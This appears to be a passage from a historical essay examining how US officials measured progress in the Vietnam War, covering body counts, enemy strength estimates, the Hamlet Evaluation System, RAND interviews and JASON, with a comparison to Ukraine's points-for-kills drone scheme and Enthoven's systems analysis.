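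The best-known example is Operation Speedy Express, which the US 9th Infantry Division carried out in the crowded Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969. The division reported killing more than 10,000 enemy soldiers but captured 748 weapons, about one for every 14 bodies. It explained that many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own, and that helicopters had killed many people at night, when nobody could search the ground. Both probably happened, but the Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If most of those were deaths, and the division included them in its count, about half of the enemy soldiers it reported killing were civilians.

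Headquarters could check the body count against the number of captured weapons, because a battalion that claimed a rifle had to produce it. Anyone who compared the two counts could have seen from the reports alone that something was wrong in the Delta.

Exaggerated body counts can put the crossover point, when enemy losses exceed replacements, in the wrong year, because analysts estimated replacements separately, from prisoners and captured documents. Officials knew that units exaggerated, but the Pentagon Papers note that the overstatement was "reasonably consistent", so a rising count should still mean rising losses. This is a fair argument about trends, since if every report is 30 percent too high, deaths have still doubled when the reports double. But finding the crossover point requires the actual number of losses.

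### How many enemies were there?

Attrition also required knowing how large the enemy force was. In 1966 Westmoreland's headquarters put the total at about 280,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst studying Viet Cong morale, noticed that so many guerrillas were deserting that a force of that size should have been falling apart. After going through captured documents, he concluded that the true number was at least twice as high.

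Much of the difference came from disagreement over whom to count. The Viet Cong included soldiers, part-time village militias, political organizers, and tax collectors. Westmoreland's staff wanted to leave out the militias, which had few weapons and included old people and teenagers. Excluding them was reasonable for estimating how many battalions might attack a city. But militia members also planted mines and booby traps, and the body count included those killed by American troops.

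Leaving people out of an estimate of enemy strength but counting them among the enemy dead makes an army appear to shrink faster than it does. For example, suppose the communists have 300,000 soldiers and 120,000 militia, and lose 100,000 people in a year, 30,000 of them militia. An analyst who counts only soldiers in the first figure but includes militia in the losses will subtract 100,000 from 300,000, when the army has lost only 70,000 soldiers.

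The headquarters had another reason for preferring the lower number. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that including the militias would raise the total to more than 420,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He expected reporters to draw a gloomy conclusion. The intelligence agencies adopted the lower figures that autumn. *Part IV C 6 c* of the Pentagon Papers quotes Westmoreland's year-end assessment, which described an enemy losing its hold on the population and having trouble finding recruits. A few weeks later the communists attacked cities all over South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and the agencies raised their estimates.

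In 1982 CBS broadcast a documentary accusing Westmoreland's command of deliberately understating the enemy's strength. Westmoreland sued for libel but dropped the case before the jury reached a verdict. Edwin Moïse, a historian at Clemson University, thinks the documentary did well in showing that officers had distorted the estimates, because several military intelligence officers testified that their superiors had pressed them to keep the numbers down. Inspecting bodies could not have caught this gaming, because even an honest count of the dead would have gone into a calculation that started with the wrong figure for enemy strength.

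### Who started the fighting?

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for more troops than the roughly 480,000 already approved. His "minimum essential" request was for about 84,000 more, and his "optimum" request was for about 200,000 more. Alain Enthoven's Systems Analysis office, which had helped quantify nuclear deterrence, used calculations to argue against the increase. Its memoranda are in the Pentagon Papers.

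The office began by accepting Westmoreland's theory. It assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to the size of the friendly force, and compared the projected losses with 3,265 men a week, the rate that American intelligence thought the enemy could sustain indefinitely.

| American force | Weekly enemy losses at the early 1967 rate | Weekly enemy losses at the 1966 average |
|---|---|---|
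| Already approved | 3,188 | 2,121 |
| With the "minimum essential" increase | 3,404 | 2,265 |
| With the "optimum" increase | 3,696 | 2,460 |

At the 1966 rate, none of these forces would reach the crossover point. At the early 1967 rate, which was unusually high, 200,000 more Americans would push enemy losses 431 a week above what the enemy could replace. The office calculated that eliminating the enemy force would then take more than ten years. It would take about 12 years if that force numbered 280,000, and nearly 19 if the militias were included. Westmoreland had told Johnson that the larger increase might end the war in two years. He presumably expected Hanoi to give up long before its force was eliminated, but he could not predict from the table when that would happen.

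The analysts then challenged the assumption. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, American forces had grown by 23 percent, but enemy losses had risen by only 13 percent. To find out why, they sorted detailed accounts of 56 firefights from that year, all involving at least a platoon, by how each fight had begun.

| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
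| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 | 30.4% |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 | 23.2% |
| Americans ran into dug-in enemy troops they did not expect | 7 | 12.5% |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they knew about | 3 | 5.4% |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 8.9% |
| Both sides were surprised | 4 | 7.1% |

The enemy had chosen to stand and fight in the 47 fights covered by the first five rows, 84 percent of the total. An Army study of other battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them.

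So the communists could largely decide how many men to lose. When they wanted to save soldiers, they avoided contact, and the Americans had trouble finding them however many troops they deployed. The office thought the communists could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week regardless of what the United States did. Thomas Thayer, who directed the office's work on Southeast Asia, later reported the same finding in *War Without Fronts* (1985), using data from the whole American war.

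A high body count was supposed to show that American pressure was working, but it might equally have meant that the communists had decided to attack that month. This is the most damaging objection to the body count, because it would hold even if every report had been honest and every estimate of enemy strength correct. The evidence that the count was a weak proxy for progress came from counting something else.

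Fifty-six fights is a small sample, and soldiers are more likely to write a detailed account of an ambush than of an uneventful firefight. Even if the enemy started most fights, the table doesn't show that it could hold its losses to 2,000 a week, because shelling and bombing also killed people who had not chosen to fight. The fact that losses rose and fell with the communists' own offensives is better evidence that the enemy could control them.

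Westmoreland's side could reply with Taylor's argument that the Viet Cong needed access to the villages for food and recruits, and that the Americans could attack base areas which the enemy had to defend or abandon with heavy losses. Guerrillas who hid to save their men would therefore risk losing the villages and their bases. This argument would have been good if the Americans and South Vietnamese had been able to hold the villages in the meantime, but the office noted that in the northern provinces fewer people lived in areas classed as secure at the end of 1966 than at the beginning.

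The analysts' own methods could be crude. In another paper they calculated how many American battalions the war required. They reasoned that 46 battalions sent out on good intelligence had been enough to handle 151 enemy battalions, since the enemy had not won a battle. They concluded that one American battalion could deal with three of the enemy's. Adding 34 battalions for patrols gave a requirement of 80, or 28 fewer than the approved program. The enemy's failure to win battles was an odd test, because they had just argued that the enemy was content to wait. To their credit, the analysts said the ratio needed checking against results in the field.

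Enthoven's memorandum for McNamara also discussed at length factors that nobody had counted. It described the war as a race between the building of a South Vietnamese nation and the American public's loss of patience, and argued that more troops would speed up the loss of patience. According to the Pentagon Papers, McNamara already believed most of this, and the firefight data was the kind of support he appreciated. Johnson still approved an increase that summer, though a smaller one, which the Pentagon Papers call "Slightly More of the Same".

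### One indicator among many

*No Sure Victory* (2011), by the Army officer and historian Gregory Daddis, shows that the Army measured much more than the body count, contrary to the usual account. Its monthly progress reports covered force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, weapons lost, the security of roads and bases, and control of population and territory. In Daddis's view, the Army collected far more data than it could analyze and never worked out which figures mattered, problems that accurate body counts would not have solved.

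Much of the record supports him. Only one of the Honolulu goals was about enemy losses. The Pentagon's tally at the end of 1966 included the number of battalions available, the ratio of enemy to allied dead (up from 3.3 to 4.2) and the number of enemy incidents (down 19 percent). It also listed 1,091 hamlets that the government planned to pacify, which the Pentagon Papers dismiss as evidence of plans, not results. *Conduct of the War*, a volume of a study that the Army later commissioned, criticizes the military's habit of trying to solve problems with organization, hardware and "quantifiable data". It argues that this approach defeats itself when it leaves no room for common sense.

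Having many indicators made progress hard to judge, because some would always be improving and nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a bad result. Enemy attacks by a battalion or more fell by over half in late 1966, while small attacks nearly tripled. That could mean that the communists were beaten, or that they had gone back to guerrilla warfare. At a press conference in early 1967, McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that enemy casualties had risen by 40 to 50 percent and had greatly reduced the enemy's effectiveness, but also that serious enemy activity had increased substantially. The *Chicago Tribune*, not an antiwar paper, suggested that some of the figures must be wrong.

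Daddis is right that headquarters collected many indicators, but his evidence is mostly about what was collected, and one indicator can still dominate the others. The body count governed officers' careers and requests for troops, where it did the most harm. A lieutenant whose colonel wanted bodies gained little from reporting open roads. The body count also mattered most when senior leaders were deciding how many troops to send, because Westmoreland's theory of victory depended on enemy losses. Systems Analysis wrote in May 1967 that attrition had a "central role" in his headquarters' thinking.

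McNamara's conduct does not fit the legend well either. In his October 1966 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he allowed for exaggeration in the reports and still thought the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year. But he saw no sign of a break in enemy morale, and he wrote that the enemy seemed able to more than replace its losses. He had noticed what the count left out and still kept sending troops, though fewer than the generals wanted. It is hard to blame that decision on a statistic he had already told the president not to rely on.

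### Ukraine's points for kills

Ukraine has brought back the body count with much better evidence. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a scheme, first tried in 2024, in which units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill and each piece of equipment they destroy. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Units spend the points in an online government market on drones and other equipment, on top of what the army issues them. By April 2026, 95 percent of drone units had joined and the market had delivered more than 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

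Requiring video deals with most of what Kinnard's generals complained about. An officer who sends his men back for a higher number gets nothing unless they also bring footage. But a video can show a man fall without showing whether he died, and the official monthly totals combine the killed with the seriously wounded. ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’* (2026) reports that every strike has video confirmation, but ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military outlet repeating the minister who promoted the scheme. The count also omits deaths that nobody filmed, so it could be too low.

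Rewards still change what soldiers do, even when nobody cheats. After Ukraine's government raised the value of an infantryman from two points to six, confirmed kills doubled within a month, according to UNITED24 Media, which has links to the government. Russia had not sent twice as many men, so drone crews had presumably switched to infantry from other targets or begun filming kills they would not have bothered to record before. The government wanted crews to target more infantry, but this means that a rise in the count is partly a result of the higher reward.

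Ukrainian officials seem to understand this, and they keep changing the point values. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found that in August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, because drones had made tanks less important. The government later doubled the reward for infantry again, to 12, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. It also began giving points to reconnaissance units for spotting targets and to supply teams for using unmanned vehicles, which is useful work that a count of kills would have left out. American commanders in Vietnam had no such list of values, so a dead porter and a dead battalion commander each added one to the body count.

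Comparing enemy losses with recruitment is as uncertain as it was in 1967. In spring 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister, said that Russia's losses had exceeded its recruitment for the fifth month in a row, according to NDTV. Losses that month were a little over 35,200. This is the crossover point again, and the videos can support only the loss figure. Wounded men also return to the front. If half of the 35,200 were wounded and a third of those recovered, Russia would get back nearly 5,900 soldiers who are not counted as recruits.

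Fedorov also said in January 2026 that Ukraine aimed to kill 50,000 Russians a month, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* explains that the purpose is to make Russia's losses too high for Moscow to sustain the war. Neither report explains why Moscow could sustain losses of 35,000 but not 50,000. Like McNamara's 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population, the figure is a guess about how much loss another government will bear.

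Attrition nevertheless makes more sense for Ukraine than it did for Westmoreland. The Viet Cong could hide and wait, because they would win if the Americans went home, whereas Russian soldiers have to attack to take land that Ukraine holds. But Russian commanders decide how many assaults to order, and NDTV reports that their mass assaults add to the toll. In March 2026 Russia lost more than 35,300 men by Ukraine's count and was still making small advances. If Russia stopped attacking, Ukraine's defense would have worked, but Ukraine would miss its target by a long way that month.

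## Could resolve and loyalty have been measured in Vietnam?

In early 1962 McNamara was listing the figures he would use to follow the war in Vietnam. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general who had advised the governments of the Philippines and South Vietnam, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara penciled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased the entry, remarking sarcastically that he couldn't measure that.

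The evidence for this story is thin. It comes from *Why Vietnam Matters*, a memoir that Rufus Phillips published in 2008, 46 years after the conversation. Phillips had worked for Lansdale in Vietnam and admired him, and he presumably heard the story from Lansdale, who had lost the argument about how to fight the war. The exchange may well have happened much as Phillips describes, but it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon did over the next ten years. Americans made several serious attempts to find out what villagers and enemy soldiers felt, and McNamara himself asked for the best known of them.

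### Grading the hamlets

At McNamara's request, the US mission in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967 to track pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Every month, the American officer advising each district filled in a worksheet for each of its hamlets. The worksheet covered 35 topics, some about security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defenses, and others about development, such as schools, clinics and public works.

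The adviser gave each main item a letter from A to E. To score a hamlet, analysts converted the letters to points, from five for an A to one for an E, and averaged them. A hamlet rated B on every development item and D on every security item would therefore get a C, the same as a hamlet rated C on every item.

The item closest to Lansdale's x-factor was the government's "response to popular aspirations". Even for this item, an American officer judged the government's actions, and nobody had to ask the villagers what they wanted.

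*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) checked the grades for the Army. The researchers interviewed 40 district advisers, 22 of whom spoke no Vietnamese. Nine in ten advisers said they relied on their own knowledge of the district, and three in four said they relied on the district chief, a South Vietnamese official whose work the grades reflected. The tally of sources that advisers named has no entry for ordinary villagers.

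The team then sent students from Saigon University to interview 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. They turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades for the same places. They also made their own judgment from all the interviews. The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

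| Compared with the advisers' grades | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' judgment | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of grades that the other accounts for. That share is 28 percent for security and 0.5 percent for the villagers' answers.

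Pool and colleagues still called the system "basically sound", partly because hamlet averages usually fell within one letter of the advisers' grade. The villagers' average did so in 69 percent of hamlets, but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 percent. The adviser graded the hamlet more than a full letter better than the villagers did in another 29 percent, and more than a full letter worse in 2 percent.

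These figures are somewhat unfair to the advisers. The students could not safely visit hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, and 82 percent of the hamlets they visited were graded B or C. Correlations tend to be low when the hamlets in a sample are similar, so the advisers may have been better at telling a safe hamlet from a dangerous one than the table suggests. The interviews with villagers also contained too little about security to grade it separately. Pool and colleagues noted that they had tested only whether observers agreed, because nobody had a true measure of pacification to check whether any of them was right.

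So the advisers probably had a fair idea of where the fighting was, but the study gives little reason to think they knew how villagers saw the government. According to Hunt's *New Directions*, President Nixon's White House later considered the system's findings vague and ambiguous.

### A rounding rule becomes an experiment

The United States hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective score. Under the revised system, advisers collected answers to 169 questions, and a computer worked out the grade in four steps:

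1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and began each group by treating all five grades as equally likely.
2. It adjusted those chances using Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. An answer that was common in secure hamlets and rare in insecure ones raised the chance of an A.
3. It turned the chances into points and rounded to a whole number. A 60 percent chance of an A, 30 percent of a B and 10 percent of a C gives 4.5, which rounds up to 5, or an A. With 59, 31 and 10 percent the total is 4.49, which rounds down to a B.
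4. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left.

The second step needed a table of how often each answer would occur in each kind of hamlet, and nobody had such data. For one of the groups, the designers mailed field officers a survey asking them to estimate the frequencies. The officers' guesses varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. This is close to Yankelovich's second step, which is to give an arbitrary number to something nobody has measured. The resulting scores did, however, move with real changes in security.

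Air Force planners used the hamlet grades, among other things, to decide where to send bombers, and they saw only the rounded letter. A hamlet at 4.49 was hardly different from one at 4.51, but planners were more willing to bomb the one that appeared as a B. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) used the rounding to compare hamlets just below the cutoffs with hamlets just above them, a use the designers had never intended.

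The computer had never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from the probability tables, which they found in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM.

Hamlets just below a cutoff came under air or artillery fire in a larger share of the remaining months of American involvement than hamlets just above it. The difference was 4.4 percentage points, against an average of 26 percent. Before they were scored, the two groups had been hit about equally often and were similar in most other ways. Scores from 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, had no effect on later bombing. The grades also had no immediate effect on where ground troops went, so air strikes are the likely cause of any later differences between the two groups.

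| | Average | Estimated effect of average bombing compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Village government collecting taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Children with access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

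The number of guerrilla squads is the most informative result because their members were local people. A rise in that number suggests that bombing brought in new recruits, whereas a regular Viet Cong unit might have moved in from elsewhere.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. Bombing differed by only 4.4 points across the cutoffs, and these figures imply that guerrilla squads differed by about 4.5. To estimate the effect of average bombing, Dell and Querubin in effect multiplied that small gap by six, which also multiplied any error by six. Their margin of error for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to about 49 points. The estimates also apply only to places where a letter grade could change a planner's decision. The Air Force would have bombed a hamlet that it knew contained an important target, whatever the hamlet's grade.

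Another worry is that the American advisers supplied both the scores and most of the results, and might have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing. However, military records and surveys of villagers support the same conclusion, and the effects looked similar in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials collected the data alone.

Pentagon analysts could have made a simple version of this comparison in 1971. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell had published the idea in 1960, comparing students just above and below the cutoff for an academic award. The analysts would have needed to save one extra number for each hamlet, its value before rounding.

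### What prisoners and defectors said

Interviewers working for RAND took a more direct approach by questioning about 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors between 1964 and 1968. The transcripts ran to tens of thousands of pages, in which people described why they had joined, what they ate, what they feared and what they thought of their officers.

Some of the project's results still look useful. One RAND analyst compared men who had volunteered for the Viet Cong with men it had drafted. As Dell and Querubin describe the study, the volunteers were more likely to have been poor and to have a grievance against the government, such as a false accusation or the killing of a relative by government troops. Officials could have used this finding to try to reduce the number of volunteers.

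Washington most wanted to know whether the enemy would give up, and two RAND analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same transcripts. Leon Goure, a specialist on the Soviet Union who took over the project at the end of 1964, reported that air strikes and shelling were wearing down Viet Cong morale and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for attracting the bombs. Officials who hoped that bombing was working liked his briefings, and the project grew.

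Konrad Kellen, a German refugee who had worked in psychological warfare for the US Army in the Second World War, read the interviews at RAND's office in California. He concluded that American pressure had barely weakened the enemy's motivation and that enemy forces were unlikely to give in. In 1969 he was one of six RAND analysts who publicly called for the United States to withdraw.

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell gives an example of how Kellen read interview transcripts. When asked, a captured Viet Cong captain said he did not think his side could win. Many pages later, he said the Americans could not win either. A reader looking for low morale could stop at the first answer. Kellen thought the second answer changed the meaning of the first, because the captain's decision to fight did not depend on who he thought would win.

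"Morale" can mean how soldiers feel or whether they keep fighting, and many of the men interviewed were hungry, frightened and homesick but had gone on fighting for years. The sample was also skewed. Defectors had by definition given up, and prisoners were talking to people employed by their captors. If 5 percent of a force defects in a year, analysts can learn very little about the other 95 percent from even a perfect survey of the defectors.

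Kellen turned out to be right, but an official in 1966 could not have known that from the transcripts alone. The official could have compared each man's conclusion with other evidence. If morale was collapsing, the Viet Cong should have had trouble keeping its units up to strength, but the CIA found that its full-time combat forces were growing.

### The scientists' verdict on the bombing

At the end of August 1966, McNamara received a blunter judgment from JASON, a group of leading academic scientists who advised the Pentagon. The summer study he had requested concluded that the bombing of North Vietnam had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its existing level.

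The reasons were mostly physical. North Vietnam was a farming country with few factories to destroy, and Soviet and Chinese aid had more than replaced what the bombs had damaged. Its roads and trails could also carry far more than the communist forces in the South needed. McNamara later told a Senate subcommittee that those forces reportedly needed about 15 tons of outside supplies a day, apart from food. Even five times that amount would have filled only a few trucks.

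The scientists also saw no tangible sign that bombing had weakened North Vietnam's resolve, and they criticized the original planners for ignoring historical evidence that bombing a society tends to unite it. Although these physicists had every incentive to produce a formula, they told the secretary of defense that they had no firm basis for calculating how much bombing it would take to change Hanoi's policy, or whether any feasible amount would be enough.

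The study strongly influenced McNamara. He flew to Massachusetts in early September to question its members, and in October he told Johnson that bombing had neither significantly reduced infiltration nor "cracked the morale of Hanoi". He recommended holding the bombing at its current level and building the scientists' alternative, a barrier of mines and electronic sensors across the infiltration routes. The Joint Chiefs disagreed and called the air campaign one of the president's two "trump cards", and Johnson let the campaign expand.

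JASON was only one cause of McNamara's change of mind. He was already disappointed by that summer's attacks on North Vietnam's oil depots, which had destroyed most of the large tanks without causing a serious shortage. But he did accept a report that said the enemy's will had been underestimated, which fits poorly with the legend that he had erased the x-factor four years earlier.

### Looking for a breaking point

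In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980), the political scientist John Mueller asked whether American leaders had been foolish to expect Hanoi to give in. Their strategy depended on the belief, based partly on past wars, that the communists would stop once they had suffered enough. Mueller found that the communists' military losses, as a share of their population, were almost without precedent in modern history.

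Vietnam's later figures allow a rough check, implying 570,000 to 870,000 communist combat deaths. If the communists were drawing on about 20 million people, mostly in the North, they lost 2.9 to 4.4 percent of them. The same share of the American population in 1965 would have been 5.5 to 8.5 million people.

An American planner who studied earlier wars would therefore have expected Hanoi to stop sooner, which was reasonable but wrong. Such a planner would have misjudged the enemy's will rather than overlooked it. Westmoreland's crossover point and the bombing campaign were both partly guesses about will.

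More historical data would not have supplied a better number, because the countries that lost the largest share of their people were not always the ones that gave up. In the First World War, Russia lost roughly 2 million soldiers from a population of about 170 million, a little over 1 percent, and its army fell apart in 1917. France lost about 1.4 million from 40 million, or 3.5 percent, and was on the winning side.

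Mueller thought the losses were especially puzzling because conquering the South was far from essential to North Vietnam's survival as a state. Its leaders might not have accepted that description, since many had spent their adult lives fighting France for one independent Vietnam, and they regarded the South as part of their own country. That history was public in 1965 and should have made planners doubt that Hanoi would behave like an average government, but they could not have used it to work out whether Hanoi would give up at losses of 2 percent, 5 percent or not at all.

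### What officials could have known

Villagers' attitudes could be measured, within limits. Starting in March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers ran a monthly opinion survey of 15 people in each of six randomly chosen hamlets in every province, or nearly 4,000 people a month across 44 provinces. The method was not new, and students working for Pool and colleagues had already conducted interviews in contested districts in 1967. But nobody regularly asked the rural population about the war in the five years after the first large American combat units arrived in 1965.

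Survey answers would have needed careful interpretation. Oleksiw's *May Opinion Trend Survey Results (Viet-Nam)* reports that in a May 1970 survey of 637 adults in Saigon, more people than before answered "don't know" when asked about their confidence in the government. They may have been unsure, or wary of telling a stranger what they thought. People would have been more afraid in a hamlet that the Viet Cong visited at night.

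Loyalty also had more than one dimension. In the RAND paper *Conversations with Rural Vietnamese*, Benoit (1970) reported that most rural people had lost faith in the Viet Cong since the Tet offensive. He also thought that the American way of fighting put them in more danger than the Viet Cong did, and that corruption was widespread among government officials. A single scale from support for the government to support for the communists would not have been able to represent someone who had lost faith in both.

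Other measurements had little influence. The Systems Analysis office sent out about 350 copies of a regular report on the war each month, to readers including the White House and the main commands. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the report's 50 issues, which include articles on the attitude surveys and one titled "What the Vietnamese Peasant Thinks". The commander of the US Army in Vietnam praised the report in 1967 for recognizing "factors that defy quantified expression". When the office asked readers how they used it, policy making accounted for only 11 percent of the uses they listed. The JASON study changed McNamara's mind, but he could not persuade the president.

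The American public's patience was the best-measured kind of resolve in the war. In August 1965, 24 percent of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake. By October 1967, 47 percent did. An analyst could have plotted those figures alongside Westmoreland's forecasts, and Enthoven's office came close to doing so when it described the war as a race against American patience.

Even a perfect survey of southern villagers would not have revealed Hanoi's breaking point, because a few men in the North Vietnamese Politburo would decide when to stop. American interviewers could not reach them, and they may not have known their own limit. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that South Vietnam and the United States had largely beaten the insurgency by 1970, and that the North Vietnamese army won the war in 1975 with a conventional invasion. Historians dispute how complete that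 earlier success was, but tanks did take Saigon, and the hamlet scores were never designed to predict whether Hanoi would invade.

Officials could have tested their strategy without knowing Hanoi's breaking point by asking what the war would require if Hanoi never reached one. The Systems Analysis office did roughly this in 1967 and estimated that the war would take more than ten years, even with 200,000 more troops and the most favorable loss rate.

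## What can a single number do that judgment cannot?

Enthoven and Smith wrote *How Much Is Enough?* partly to answer the charge that arithmetic had replaced thought in McNamara's Pentagon. They argued that the military services' requests rested on judgments too, and that writing a judgment out as a calculation at least lets other people find its errors. Enthoven had said much the same in an interview in December 1968, near the end of his time in office. He thought a question such as how many missiles to buy had many bad answers but no best one, and that analysis could help a government avoid the bad ones.

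### Finding the hidden assumption

To illustrate the older way of working, Enthoven cited a 1961 Navy study of how many Polaris submarines the country needed. The Navy started with a list of targets and worked back through the probabilities to a number of submarines. Enthoven called it a very neat analysis, but it never mentioned the Air Force, which then controlled most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons. A secretary of defense would have had to read the whole study, not just hear its conclusion, to notice the omission.

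McNamara insisted that his office see every study done in the department. Enthoven had advised against this because he feared officers would press analysts to distort any study the secretary would read. McNamara told his staff it was their job to keep the studies honest, and Enthoven later thought McNamara had been right.

The method worked best in the dispute over missile defense for American cities. McNamara told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army either to agree on the calculations or to write down exactly where they differed. They started with dozens of disagreements, including one about a plan to place interceptors between cities and decide at the last minute which cities to save. When they ran the figures with and without the plan, the results hardly changed, so they stopped arguing about it.

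Few people had discussed the most important assumption, which was that the Soviet Union would not respond by adding warheads and decoys. If it did, the defense would be ineffective. The Army had made this assumption, but nobody had written it down. Its analysts had simply used the official intelligence forecasts of Soviet forces, which were based on the premise that the United States would have no missile defense.

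Enthoven thought nobody could calculate the probability of a Soviet response, so his staff showed McNamara what would happen under each possible response and left the judgment to him. For other uncertain quantities, they used a low, a high and a most likely value. If all three led to the same decision, the uncertainty did not matter. If they didn't, the secretary might want to buy some insurance. Enthoven recalled in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right* that in the early 1960s McNamara approved an extra Minuteman factory that planners expected never to use. The factory would save time if the Soviet force grew faster than expected, and it cost much less than building the missiles in advance.

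Enthoven opposed the missile defense and was describing his own success, but his reasoning is easy to check. It also applies to McNamara's figures. Until 1968 the Pentagon assumed in its budgets that the Vietnam War would end by June, so Congress did not see the war's full expected cost. A written assumption can be as misleading as an unwritten one if officials have a reason to keep it and nobody makes them defend it.

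He also claimed, less convincingly, that good numerical work frees a secretary to think about what nobody can measure, since the secretary no longer has to straighten out the arithmetic. McNamara had clear and careful arithmetic on Skybolt, but he treated the effect on Britain as something to deal with afterward.

### What the services asked for

In 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed on the forces they wanted for the coming years. According to Enthoven, those forces would have cost $110 billion. The administration had asked Congress for about $80 billion the year before, and Congress had cut that substantially. Under McNamara's system the secretary saw what the chiefs' forces would cost, what forces the comptroller's budget would buy, and several options in between.

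The largest rejected requests were for nuclear weapons, including the Strategic Air Command's 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara also refused to put the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber, into production. Its supporters argued that crews could take off on warning and turn back after a false alarm. Enthoven replied that the crews would have to take off on warning because the bomber was so vulnerable on the ground, which made recall "a by-product of its deficiency". A missile in a protected silo did not have to be launched on warning. This is a good answer to the claim that recall makes bombers superior, but a president who launched a missile by mistake still could not call it back.

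The office's calculations were sometimes useful because they put a price on a goal that everybody shared. Coal producers and railroads wanted the government to restrict imports of the heavy oil that Northeastern power stations burned, so that the stations would buy more coal and create jobs in Appalachia. Enthoven's economists found that each extra job would cost electricity users at least $12,000 a year, well above a typical family's income at the time. The figure showed that the government could help many more miners by spending the money another way, although it did not measure what a job means to an unemployed miner.

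The services' figures were often poor. In *Books*, his Time review of *How Much Is Enough?*, Lawrence Barrett reports that military and civilian planners took from 1961 to 1966 to agree on how to count tactical aircraft. The military had been counting only those assigned to combat units, which left out large reserves. Enthoven and Smith complained that even in 1971 nobody in the system really knew what an infantry division cost.

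The gap between a request and an approved budget overstates what analysis saved, because a secretary with no analysts would not have bought everything requested. Congress would have refused some of it, and officers who expected cuts had a reason to ask for more than they wanted. Enthoven allowed for this when he said that rejecting missile defense had saved many tens of billions of dollars only if one assumed that the government would otherwise have built it.

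The office also made mistakes. Enthoven told Senator Henry Jackson's committee that large errors in estimating the cost of new weapons had become much less likely, but within a year many weapons were costing far more than his staff had projected. The F-111, a fighter-bomber that McNamara wanted the Air Force and Navy to share, was a failure. Enthoven and Smith blamed McNamara for letting each service demand more than one airplane could deliver. That may be true, but Enthoven also said more generally that bad results had usually come from too little analysis, and explaining failures this way keeps any of them from counting as evidence against the method.

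### The office and the war

According to Barrett's review, Enthoven and Smith said that their office had little part in running the Vietnam War and complained that "no one" had insisted on a systematic effort to understand it. The office produced studies that cast doubt on attrition, but the Joint Chiefs dismissed its work, and the studies came after the main decisions.

Enthoven was already saying in 1968 that analysis played little part in military operations and should play more. But his office had helped supply bombs for Vietnam before it had much say in whether they were doing any good. In 1966 he was flying to Hawaii about once a month to review bomb production and make sure that the supply met the need.

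The claim is therefore mostly right about the office, and Thayer's later analysis of the fighting supports it. But it does not excuse McNamara, who had the authority to demand the evaluation that Enthoven and Smith said was missing. Barrett noticed that they avoided blaming him and did not satisfactorily explain why he had not applied his own quantitative methods to his largest undertaking.

### The critics of the 1960s

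In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt the Pentagon's approach, under the name Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). His order brought the approach to the attention of people who studied politics rather than weapons.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in a 1966 article that efficiency is not a neutral standard. An economist can find the cheapest way to reach a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal, and politics is largely an argument about that choice. Decisions also have political consequences that do not appear in a budget. An official may use up favors, make enemies or endanger an ally's reelection. Enthoven had run into this problem when his office tried to close old Army posts in South Dakota. He said the owner of a drugstore across the street would threaten to give $1,000 to his senator's next opponent, and the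 senator would fight to keep the post open. Closing the post would save money but lose a vote on some other part of the defense program.

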